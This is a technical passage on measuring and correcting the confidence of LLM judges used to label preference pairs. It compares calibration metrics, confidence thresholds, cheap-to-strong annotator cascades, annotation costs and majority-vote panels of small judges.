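With 500 pairs and these bins, even a perfectly calibrated annotator would show an error of about 1.7 points by chance, and narrower bins would add more noise. A difference of a point or two between candidates is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

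The result also depends on whether confidence is tested against one person's choice or the majority's, and the company has to decide which of these it should predict. Because people often disagree, an annotator that is rightly sure which response is more popular can look badly overconfident when tested against single labels. For predicting one person's choice, *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to match the distribution of human verdicts, so that a pair on which people split 60–40 gets a confidence near 60%.

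Human labels without a tie option hide part of that spread. Zhang and colleagues prove that a 70–30 split between A and B could come from a group in which everyone has a preference, or from one in which half see no difference, 35% prefer A and 15% prefer B.

### Knowing which labels are shakier

An overconfident annotator can still be useful if it gives its correct labels more confidence than its mistakes. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the table above, agreement rises from bin to bin, and the AUROC is 0.72 if all pairs in a bin count as tied.

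An annotator that gave every label a confidence of 80% and was right 80% of the time would have a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. The company would know how many labels were wrong but not which ones.

A developer who compares confidence measures only by calibration error can choose one that doesn't identify mistakes. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested two measures on the same set of verdicts, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave on pairs from MT-Bench and which matched the human choice 73% of the time. The confidence that the judge stated as a number had a calibration error of 0.146, but its AUROC was 0.497, so it was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The probability of the verdict itself had a worse calibration error, 0.239, but a higher AUROC, 0.658.

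### Ways to get a confidence, and what they cost

| Measure | Cost per pair | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | One call | Access to token probabilities |
| Stated number | One call, slightly longer | None |
| Repeated sampling | About ten calls | Some randomness in the output |
| Agreement across orders | Two calls | Token probabilities, for a fine-grained score |
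| Score margin | No extra cost | A trained scorer |
| Simulated Annotators | Five calls, with longer prompts | Human-labelled examples and token probabilities |
| Internal probe | Almost no extra cost | The judge's weights and thousands of labelled pairs |

A developer can measure a prompted judge's confidence from the probability of its verdict token, which takes no computation beyond producing the verdict (*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, 2026). As in *Constitutional AI*, the developer rescales the probabilities of the two options so that they sum to one, and takes the larger as the confidence. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does the same for yes-or-no verdicts, after adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that can express each answer.

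But many services no longer provide token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what the main providers return. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 give the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Claude models have never had it.

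Any judge can be prompted to state its confidence as a number. The main weakness of this method is that models tend to repeat a few high round numbers.

Repeated sampling runs the judge about ten times and takes the share of runs that gave the majority verdict as its confidence. For a judge that answers at once, this is an inefficient way to estimate the token probability, and with ten runs the standard error can reach 16 percentage points. It makes more sense for a judge that reasons before answering, since each run can take a different line of argument. But a judge that makes the same mistake every time will still get a high confidence score.

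Badshah and colleagues build their confidence measure on swap-and-average. If $\bar p$ is the judge's average probability for response A across the two orders, the confidence is the larger of $\bar p$ and $1-\bar p$. For the position-biased judge in the earlier example, this gives 60%. The measure doesn't show why confidence is low, because a 60% preference in both orders gives the same result as 99% in one and 21% in the other. In their tests, averaging probabilities gave lower calibration error and higher AUROC than checking whether the two verdicts agreed, for every judge and dataset.

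A trained scorer's loss function turns the score margin into a probability, $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$. That probability is reliable only if the scorer's margins are the right size on new pairs. After several passes over a small training set, the margins may well be too large, so the company should check the probabilities with the same binning it uses for any other confidence.

### Simulated Annotators

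Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, based their measure on the way people check labels, by asking several people and seeing whether they agree. Their method, Simulated Annotators, puts $K$ examples of one person's choices into the prompt before asking about a new pair. It then repeats the question with examples from other people, $N$ times in all, and averages the probabilities:

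$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p\big(y \mid x;\, E_j\big)$$

$E_j$ is the set of $K$ examples from person $j$, and $y$ is the choice between the two responses. The main experiments used five simulated annotators with five examples each. If the five prompts gave response A probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 40% and 30%, the label would be A with a confidence of 68%.

The method was tested on AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts with human preferences. The judge models are now old, so the figures are not a reliable guide to how current models would perform.

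| Judge | Confidence measure | Agreement with people | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Verdict probability | 72.4% | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Simulated Annotators | 73.4% | 0.095 | 0.723 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Verdict probability | 64.4% | 0.293 | 0.581 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Simulated Annotators | 69.4% | 0.058 | 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B | Verdict probability | 61.8% | 0.374 | 0.457 |
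| Mistral-7B | Simulated Annotators | 68.4% | 0.075 | 0.632 |

Mistral-7B's verdict probabilities were almost useless. A calibration error of 0.374 with 61.8% agreement is what we would expect if nearly every label had a confidence of about 99%, and an AUROC below 0.5 means its mistakes tended to have slightly higher confidence than its correct labels. With Simulated Annotators, it was still less accurate than GPT-4-turbo, but its confidence separated right labels from wrong ones nearly as well as GPT-4-turbo's plain verdict probabilities did.

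This matters a good deal for a cheap annotator like the company's, which agrees with people on 65% of pairs overall. Suppose it agrees with them on 80% of the 40,000 pairs where it is most confident, and on 55% of the other 60,000. Its AUROC would be 0.63, the same as Mistral-7B's. The company could then get 40,000 labels that match the strong annotator's average accuracy at a twentieth of the price. Those pairs are likely to be the easier ones, so the strong annotator would probably do better than 80% on them, but its lead would be much smaller there than on the rest.

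The simulated people may contribute less to the method's success than its name implies. As a control, Jung and colleagues kept the examples in the GPT-4-turbo prompts but assigned their labels at random. On AlpacaEval the calibration error was still only 0.113, so about 85% of the improvement over verdict probabilities came without any information about human preferences. Averaging over different prompts makes the probabilities less extreme, which helps any overconfident judge. On summaries, random labels again removed most of the calibration error but barely changed the AUROC, from 0.731 to 0.734, while real labels raised it to 0.755. Real labels therefore seem to help more with finding the judge's mistakes than with reducing its overconfidence.

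Badshah and colleagues report that their two-order average ranks labels better than Simulated Annotators on Qwen2.5 judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Although they were testing their own method, it also needs only two calls instead of five and no labelled examples, so it is the more sensible one to try first.

### The full distribution, and what reasoning does to it

A judge that rates each response, say from 1 to 9, assigns a probability to every possible rating, but most pipelines keep only the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares this with averaging the ratings, weighted by probability, as Lee and colleagues did for their summaries. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B rated responses separately without written reasoning, averaging raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3%,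 and GPT-4o's from 84.0% to 88.0%.

Much of the gain from averaging comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of the pairs, and the average ratings picked the right response on 72% of those. The averages also give a usable margin between responses. On MT-Bench, replacing the most likely ratings with the averages reduced the squared difference between GPT-4o's preferences and people's from 0.145 to 0.097.

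Asking the judge to reason first removes much of this information. The reasoning usually reaches a conclusion before the verdict, and the verdict token just repeats it. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on RewardBench, the typical spread of its verdict probabilities was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the reasoning isn't always practical, though. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy at choosing between MT-Bench responses fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

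In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found the same problem in a common production format. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote an analysis and a verdict as structured data, more than 99% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. For three Qwen3.5 models, the AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher confidence than correct ones.

Their alternative uses the written analysis instead of the verdict token. It measures how many of the steps support the final verdict, how evenly the individual claims divide, and whether the quotations occur in the source. A small statistical model combines these signals with simpler ones such as length. With a single call to GPT-4.1-mini, this gave an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.91 on three public datasets, where the task was to check claims against evidence. But the AUROC was 0.46 on an internal test for overpromising, which depends more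 on tone than on fact. Preferences between chat responses often depend on tone too, so the method probably suits factual pairs best.

### Whether newer judges are better calibrated

Reasoning judges have smaller calibration errors on hard pairs, mostly because they are right more often. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models for a verdict and a stated confidence on JudgeBench.

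| Judge | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 0.121 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 |

If nearly all the error is overconfidence, adding a judge's accuracy to its calibration error gives its average confidence. On that assumption, Qwen3-235B-A22B and GPT-4o both averaged about 89% confidence, so the stronger judge was better calibrated because it was right more often. The weakest models in the full set scored well below 50% on a choice between two answers, so the scoring probably counts ties or unusable answers as errors, and their calibration errors of up to 0.74 need some caution.

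On easier tasks, newer models show no clear improvement in calibration. Hsiao asked ten commercial models whether texts were faithful to their sources and how confident they were in each answer. With the basic prompt, the calibration error was 8.0% for GPT-4o, 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 12.7% for GPT-5.4. It rose from 8.4% to 10.2% across three versions of Claude Sonnet. Only Gemini improved, from 17.7% for 2.5 Pro to 13.1% for 3.1 Pro. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests models on questions instead of judgments, also reports that newer models are not always better calibrated, although larger models and more reasoning generally help.

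Newer models responded better to a change in the prompt. Hsiao warned the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and asked it to argue for both answers before deciding. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error fell from 9.1% to 3.3% and GPT-5.4's from 12.7% to 9.1%. The one-sentence warning produced nearly all of the improvement. On average, the full prompt lowered the older models' accuracy by 1.8 points and raised the newer models' by 0.7.

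These tests involve single texts, so the company can't assume that the warning works as well when its annotator compares two responses. Trying it on the 500 pairs would take little effort.

### Reading confidence from inside the judge

A developer who runs an open model can estimate its confidence from the numbers inside the network instead of from its output. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes on judges that reason before giving a verdict. A probe is a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, taken at the last token of the judge's response, with the weights trained to predict whether the verdict is right. The table shows the calibration error on Frick and colleagues' collection of human votes from Chatbot Arena.

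| Judge | Stated number | Majority of ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.093 |
| Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.120 | 0.197 | 0.039 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |

The probe was clearly best for the Llama models and close to ten-run voting for Qwen, while using about a tenth of the compute. Fine-tuning a model to judge made little difference to its stated confidence.

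The advantage partly carried over to datasets the probes hadn't trained on. On JudgeBench, the probe for Llama 70B had an error of 0.077, compared with 0.145 for stated confidence. On the easier RewardBench, stated confidence did better, with an error of 0.045 against the probe's 0.067 for Llama 70B, and 0.038 against 0.145 for Llama 8B. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' cautious estimates. A judge that is always highly confident will look well calibrated on any dataset where it is nearly always right, so a low error on an easy dataset is weak evidence that its confidence can be trusted.

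The probes learned from thousands of labelled pairs, far more than the company has. The company could train a probe on public data and check it on its own 500 pairs.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If an annotator is overconfident but ranks its labels reasonably well, a developer can correct the numbers without changing the annotator. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every confidence $c$ by the same number $T$:

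$$c' = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

A $T$ above 1 moves every confidence towards 50%. The developer chooses the $T$ whose adjusted confidences best predict agreement on the calibration set, usually by minimising log loss. For the strong annotator's four bins, $T = 2$ works well.

| Original confidence | After scaling | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 56% | 56% |
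| 82% | 68% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% | 80% |
| 99.5% | 93% | 93% |

The calibration error falls from 10.9 points to about 1, but this is measured on the same pairs used to choose $T = 2$. The company should fit $T$ on, say, 300 pairs and check it on the other 200.

Platt scaling also multiplies the log-odds by a constant, then adds a second constant. If the company applies it to the probability that the first response wins, the second constant can correct for position bias, which temperature scaling alone can't do. This constant plays the same role as the fitted position term from the swap test.

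Isotonic regression allows a correction of any shape, as long as higher confidence never means lower agreement. It replaces each confidence with the agreement rate among pairs with similar confidence, and merges neighbouring groups when the one with higher confidence has lower agreement. If the annotator had matched people on 70 of the 100 pairs in the second bin and 99 of the 150 in the third, all 250 would get a confidence of 68%. This flexibility makes the method more likely to fit chance patterns in a small calibration set.

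None of these methods makes an annotator better at identifying its own mistakes. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that any strictly increasing correction leaves the AUROC unchanged because it keeps the labels in the same order. Temperature scaling could have calibrated Mistral-7B's verdict probabilities on AlpacaEval, but only by moving nearly all of them to about 62%.

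### When the mix of prompts changes

Suppose an annotator reports 90% confidence on many chat pairs and many coding pairs, but is right on 70% of the chat pairs and 90% of the coding pairs. A correction fitted on a calibration set with equal numbers of each will turn the 90% into 80%. That is right on average, but 10 points too high for chat and 10 too low for coding. If 80% of the training pairs are chat, the labels marked 80% will be right only 74% of the time.

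Afrin and Shihab measured how often such corrections fail. They had judges state how likely a single answer was to be correct in eight areas, including mathematics, summaries and code, then fitted a correction on one area and applied it to another. In the main set of 448 transfers, Platt scaling made the confidence worse than no correction in 34% of cases and isotonic regression in 33%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, did so in 13%. Fitting the temperature on 16 labels from the new area lowered this to 9%, but that difference is well within the uncertainty.

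The eight judges were small, and most were poor. Their average Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, was 0.414, while a constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25. Temperature scaling fitted on another area improved their average to about 0.27, which was still no better than the constant. Stronger judges start with better scores, so a poor correction can do more harm. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another area made confidence scores worse 55% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence also got worse on average with a Platt correction from another area, but improved with one fitted on 16 labels from the right area.

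Unlabelled pairs can't show whether an annotator's confidence can be trusted. An annotator could give identical confidences on two tasks and be right 75% of the time on one and 25% on the other, and nothing in the unlabelled data would distinguish them. Comparing the annotator's accuracy on the old and new tasks also requires labels, and it was a poor guide to whether a correction from the old task would work on the new one. The correlation was 0.25 in the main experiment and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

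The company should therefore record which task each calibration pair belongs to. It can fit a separate temperature for each task that has around 100 pairs, and use a shared temperature for tasks that have only a few. It will need fresh labels to check these temperatures whenever it changes the annotator, the judging prompt or the models that write the responses.

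## Comparing costs and escalating from a cheap annotator to a strong one

The amount a developer saves by sending only the doubtful pairs to a strong annotator depends on the total annotation bill. At current prices, that bill can be smaller than the cost of the human labels needed for testing.

### What 100,000 pairs cost

Providers charge for tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If the company shows the judge all 100,000 of its pairs in both orders, with 1,500 tokens in each prompt, the 200,000 calls use 300 million input tokens, which cost $1,200. A judge that writes 200 tokens per call adds $800, for a total of $2,000. If it reasons before each verdict and writes 2,000 tokens per call instead, the total is $9,200.

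The table repeats the calculation for other models. The GPT-6 prices come from OpenAI's price list. The prices for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, come from a price-comparison page titled *google ai pricing* and are less certain.

| Annotator | Input / output price per million tokens | 200 tokens per verdict | 2,000 tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $5,000 | $23,000 |
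| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $2,000 | $9,200 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1,000 | $4,600 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $50 | $230 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $0.04 / $0.08 | $15 | $44 |

Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer, and OpenAI also lists half-price rates. Anthropic can charge Opus 5.5 users a twentieth of the normal input price for text that repeats from call to call, so a long rubric at the start of every prompt adds little to the bill.

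The length of the verdict affects cost more here than the choice between Opus and Sonnet. It can also shrink the cost difference between two annotators. GPT-6 Sol costs 20 times as much per token as Luna, the same ratio as in the running example. But if Luna reasons for 2,000 tokens and Sol writes only 200, Sol costs 4.3 times as much per pair.

These ratios can change quickly. In July, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80% and the price of its mid-range model by 20%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The mid-range model had cost roughly 2.5 times as much as the cheapest, and after the cuts it cost 10 times as much.

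Prices were higher when the *Tulu 3* team built its dataset. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the *Tulu 3* GPT-4o labels at about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or 3.7 cents per prompt, though each prompt had several responses to rate. Opus 5.5 with short verdicts costs 2 cents per pair.

Geng and colleagues also tested a recipe with no annotator, using the same kind of rule as *Olmo 3*. The chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. An 8-billion-parameter student tuned on these pairs matched the *Tulu 3* model on a set of 11 benchmarks. The company can apply this rule to its existing pairs only if it knows which models wrote the responses and one of them is clearly weaker. If it still has to generate its pairs, this recipe is a cheap baseline to compare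 any annotator against.

### What people cost

At the rate Feng and colleagues cite, $0.0022 per token, human labels cost about 110 times as much as short verdicts from Opus 5.5. Human labeling comes to $2.20 for a pair with 1,000 tokens of text and $220,000 for 100,000 such pairs.

Even the calibration set is expensive. Labeling each of 500 pairs three times could take 180 to 260 hours at the pace Feng and colleagues measured. At the $15 an hour that Jung and colleagues paid their annotators, that would cost $2,700 to $3,900. The company could have Opus 5.5 label all 100,000 pairs for less.

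A trained scorer costs very little to run because it reads each response once and writes nothing, but the labels needed to train it can be expensive. At $2.20 per label, the 6,250 pairs in Tao and Li's smallest training set would cost about $13,750. A trained scorer makes financial sense if the company already has suitable human labels, can use a public dataset, or expects to label many more pairs later. The company would probably have to train an open model, since OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users.

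A provider's terms may also restrict using its models' outputs to train other models, especially competing ones. A preference label is an output too, so the company should check the current terms of each candidate, or the licence of an open model, before it starts.

### How many cheap labels one strong label is worth

Instead of paying 20 times as much for labels with twice the push, the company could use the cheap annotator on more pairs.

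To see how many more, count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. An annotator with accuracy $a$ then has an average of $2a-1$. Over $n$ pairs, the pushes in the right direction add up to $n(2a-1)$. The random part of the pushes grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, because much of it cancels out. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{n}\,(2a-1)$, and two sets of labels are equally useful when

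$$n_1(2a_1-1)^2 = n_2(2a_2-1)^2$$

The signal in one label is proportional to $(2a-1)^2$, where $a$ is the annotator's accuracy. This is 0.36 for a strong annotator with 80% accuracy and 0.09 for a cheap one with 65%, so one label from the strong annotator carries as much signal as four from the cheap one.

| Accuracy | Signal compared with a perfect label | Labels needed to match one at 80% |
|---|---|---|
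| 80% | 0.36 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 2.3 |
| 65% | 0.09 | 4 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 9 |
| 55% | 0.01 | 36 |

This treats the noise per pair as equal for both annotators, which is reasonable when most of that noise comes from differences between prompts and responses. If label errors were the only noise, the exchange rate would be 5.7 instead of 4.

Random mistakes in the calibration labels don't change the exchange rate on average, because they shrink both measured values of $2a-1$ by the same factor. Sampling error matters more. With 500 calibration pairs, the 95% interval around an exchange rate of 4 runs from about 2 to 7.

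Four cheap labels cost a fifth as much as one strong label, but the company would also have to write prompts and generate responses for 300,000 extra pairs. If each extra pair costs $g$ times as much as a cheap label, the cheap plan costs $4+3g$ for every 20 that the strong plan costs, so it is cheaper only if $g$ is below 5.3. In the price table, a cheap label with a short verdict costs 0.05 cents, which puts the limit at about 0.27 cents per extra pair. Two 500-token responses cost 0.05 cents from a model that charges $0.50 per million output tokens, but 1 cent from one that charges $10. The extra pairs are therefore affordable if the student or another small model writes them.

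The exchange rate also depends on which pairs the annotators mislabel. In the earlier example where both annotators made all their mistakes on close pairs, the cheap one kept 81% of the signal and the strong one 89%. Squaring the ratio gives an exchange rate of only 1.2, which leaves little reason to pay more for the strong annotator. Systematic errors have the opposite effect, and there may then be no number of cheap labels that can match one strong label.

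### Setting a threshold on the calibration set

The company needs a confidence threshold to keep only trustworthy labels. If it picks the lowest threshold at which agreement on the 500 calibration pairs meets its target, agreement on the other 100,000 pairs will often fall short, because chance affects the agreement rate on the calibration set.

Jung and colleagues use a more cautious rule. For each threshold, they count the accepted calibration pairs, $n$, and the disagreements with people among them, $k$. They then calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate:

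$$R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

$\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of disagreements in $n$ pairs when each pair has probability $R$ of disagreement, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. With 10 disagreements in 200 pairs, the observed rate is 5%. For $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 7.6%, because if that were the true rate, 200 pairs would contain 10 or fewer disagreements 10% of the time.

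Suppose the company wants the labels it accepts from its strong annotator to match human labels at least 85% of the time. Using the four confidence bins from the calibration example, it gets these results.

| Accept labels with confidence above | Pairs accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | 14 | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 350 | 44 | 12.6% | 15.1% |
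| 70% | 450 | 78 | 17.3% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The company starts at the strictest threshold and moves down until the bound exceeds 15%. The 99% threshold passes and the 90% threshold fails, so the company keeps 99%. Its coverage, the share of pairs that get a label, is 40%. If the company had used only the observed rate, it would have accepted the 90% threshold, which has 70% coverage. Testing a few thresholds between 90% and 99% would probably recover some of the lost coverage.

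The order of the tests matters because if the company tried 50 thresholds and kept the loosest one that passed, it would have many chances to accept a bad threshold by luck. If it moves from strict to loose, it can accept a bad threshold only if the first one that truly misses the target passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening.

Enough calibration pairs must reach the strictest threshold for its test to pass. With a 15% limit, that takes at least 15 pairs, even with a perfect record. If the company starts with a threshold that only five calibration pairs reach, the first test will fail and the company will accept nothing.

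Badshah and colleagues pursue the same goal with a different statistical method, conformal risk control. Both approaches assume that the calibration pairs come from the same pool as the pairs the company will label.

### Adding a second annotator

In a cascade, the cheapest annotator evaluates every pair first, and pairs below its threshold go to the next annotator. Jung and colleagues set the thresholds in the same order, calibrating the first annotator on the whole calibration set, the second only on the pairs the first passed on, and so on. Pairs below the last threshold get no label.

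The combined disagreement rate is a weighted average of the annotators' rates, so it meets the target whenever each annotator does. Dividing the risk of a wrong bound equally among the annotators keeps the total risk at 10%. With two annotators, each bound has to hold with 95% confidence, so 10 disagreements in 200 pairs give an upper bound of 8.3% instead of 7.6%. The second annotator also has fewer calibration pairs left, so each addition to the cascade makes the test harder to pass.

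One study tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries with human preferences. It set a target of 90% agreement and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different sets of 500 calibration pairs.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence of 90% or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
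| GPT-4-turbo, threshold from the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

A threshold set from the observed rate missed the target about half the time. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs with almost the same coverage, and GPT-4-turbo supplied only 43.5% of the cascade's labels.

On Chatbot Arena conversations, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on about 78% of pairs when it labelled every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade labelled 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91.0% of runs. GPT-4-turbo supplied only 17.5% of the labels.

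Jung and colleagues also calibrated on responses from one group of models and tested on responses from another. The cascade still met the 85% target in 91.0% of runs, but coverage fell to 55.4%. That is encouraging for a company whose response models change. However, they didn't test a change in the type of task, and Afrin and Shihab found that calibration often failed when the task type changed.

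The reported savings depend on how the judges measure confidence. For the 85% target, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.85 times as much as one plain GPT-4-turbo pass over the data. Using one prompt per judge reduced this to 0.66 times the cost of the GPT-4-turbo pass, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. For an 80% target, the cascade with one prompt per judge cost 0.22 times as much as GPT-4-turbo alone. Replacing GPT-4-turbo with Mixtral-8x7B in that cascade lowered the cost to 0.13 times that of GPT-4-turbo alone and reduced coverage from 77.6% to 68.3% of pairs. These figures count only payments to OpenAI, not the cost of running the open models.

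Higher agreement on fewer pairs doesn't necessarily give the student more to learn from. On the Arena data, GPT-4-turbo with five simulated annotators labeled all pairs with 78.5% accuracy, while the cascade labeled 63.2% of pairs with 85.8% accuracy. By the exchange-rate formula, both sets carry about 32% of the signal that perfect labels on every pair would. A strict agreement target makes sense for evaluation, where a wrong verdict can mislead readers, but for training the company may do just as well with a looser target and more pairs.

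### When escalation stops paying

Suppose the company sets the cheap annotator's threshold to keep 60,000 pairs, on which it agrees with people 75% of the time. On the remaining 40,000, the cheap annotator does no better than chance. The strong annotator labels those with 70% accuracy, which is lower than its usual 80% because they are harder. The cascade's accuracy is then

$$0.6 \times 75\% + 0.4 \times 70\% = 73\%$$

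Every pair costs 1 for the cheap label, and the 40% escalated to the strong annotator cost another 20 each, so the average cost is 9 per pair. Using the strong annotator alone would cost 20 per pair and reach 80%.

In general, let $c$ and $C$ be the cheap and strong annotators' costs per pair, and $k$ the share of pairs the cheap one keeps. The cascade costs $c+(1-k)C$, which is less than $C$ when

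$$k > \frac{c}{C}$$

The company saves money if the cheap annotator keeps more than 5% of pairs rather than escalating them. If measuring confidence takes five cheap calls per pair, the break-even point rises to 25%.

But a cascade that saves money may still be little better than assigning pairs at random. At the same average cost of 9, the company could send a random 42% of pairs to the strong annotator and the rest to the cheap one, with no confidence measure. Accuracy would be 71.3%, only 1.7 points below the cascade's.

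For the cascade to win this comparison, the strong annotator's lead on the escalated pairs, $L_e$, has to be large enough compared with its lead on all pairs, $L$:

$$L_e > L \times \frac{C}{C-c}$$

The extra factor accounts for the cheap call that the cascade wastes on every escalated pair. In the example, $L$ is 15 points and $L_e$ is 20, above the required 15.8. At a price ratio of 2.5, roughly the ratio between the two GPT-5.6 models before the July price cut, $L_e$ would have to exceed 25 points, so the random mix would be better.

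$L_e$ may well be small, because a pair can be hard for both annotators. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels on each of 600 Arena pairs. On average, 90% of people chose the more popular response on pairs the cascade labeled, and 82% on pairs it didn't. If the cheap annotator is unsure mostly because people disagree, the company will be paying the strong annotator to judge near-ties. It can estimate $L_e$ by running both annotators on the calibration pairs where the cheap one's confidence falls below its threshold.

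The next table gives dollar figures based on the prices of GPT-6 Luna and Sol with short verdicts. The last column gives the number of perfect labels that would carry the same signal if all errors were random.

| Plan | Cost | Accuracy | Equivalent perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap annotator, all pairs | $50 | 65% | 9,000 |
| Cheap annotator, 60,000 confident pairs | $50 | 75% | 15,000 |
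| Random mix | $450 | 71.3% | 18,000 |
| Cascade | $450 | 73% | 21,000 |
| Strong annotator, all pairs | $1,000 | 80% | 36,000 |

Dropping the doubtful pairs costs nothing extra and raises the signal by two thirds, because labels no better than chance add only noise. Escalating the doubtful pairs costs $400 and adds the equivalent of 6,000 perfect labels. Spending another $550 to use the strong annotator for every pair adds 15,000. With 100,000 pairs and short verdicts, the company should use the strong annotator throughout, unless its errors fall mostly on close pairs, in which case the cheap one may be good enough.

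A cascade becomes more attractive as the annotation bill grows. It would save about $2,500 with 2,000-token verdicts from both annotators, and $55,000 with ten million pairs and short verdicts. The case for a cascade also depends on the supply of pairs being limited. If extra pairs were free and errors were random, the cheap annotator alone would give nearly four times as much signal per dollar as the cascade.

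More recent results also suggest that cascades save money more reliably than they improve labels. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a cascade matched the best language-model judge on seven sets of judgments at 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost. The accuracy gains were small. The best result among the more expensive cascades was 3.7 points above the strongest single judge in its comparison, on a dataset where that judge was weak.

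### Panels of small judges

The company could also ask several cheap annotators about each pair and take a majority vote. If seven annotators each had 65% accuracy and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 80% of the time, matching the strong annotator for about a third of the price. Real annotators fall well short of this because they make many of the same mistakes.

If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $n$ judges carry about as much information as

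$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested five small open models with two prompts each on pairs from RewardBench 2. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. On a smaller sample, the five models with one prompt each had an average accuracy of 66%, and their majority vote was right 70.5% of the time. With independent errors, it would have been right 78% of the time.

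Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average accuracy of 92% and an error correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote reached 93.3%, a small gain for three times as many frontier calls. Judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same provider.

The errors of frontier and small open judges were barely correlated (0.07). On safety comparisons, a panel of six frontier and five small judges was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three frontier judges above. On the RewardBench pairs, though, the three frontier judges did better, at 93.3% against 91.5%. A small model can give a more independent second opinion, but its lower accuracy may cancel the benefit.

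Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less independence. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, on items with 100 human labels each. Together, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right on about 94%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

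An earlier paper by Verga and colleagues found that panels of small models outperformed a single large judge. Kohli argues that the two results are compatible because that paper compared its panels with the average judge. A majority vote usually does better than the panel's average member, but it can do worse than the best one. The company can use its human labels to find its best annotator, so that annotator is the right comparison. Kohli picked the best judge after seeing the results, which slightly favours that judge, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 6.5 points on 1,000 items.

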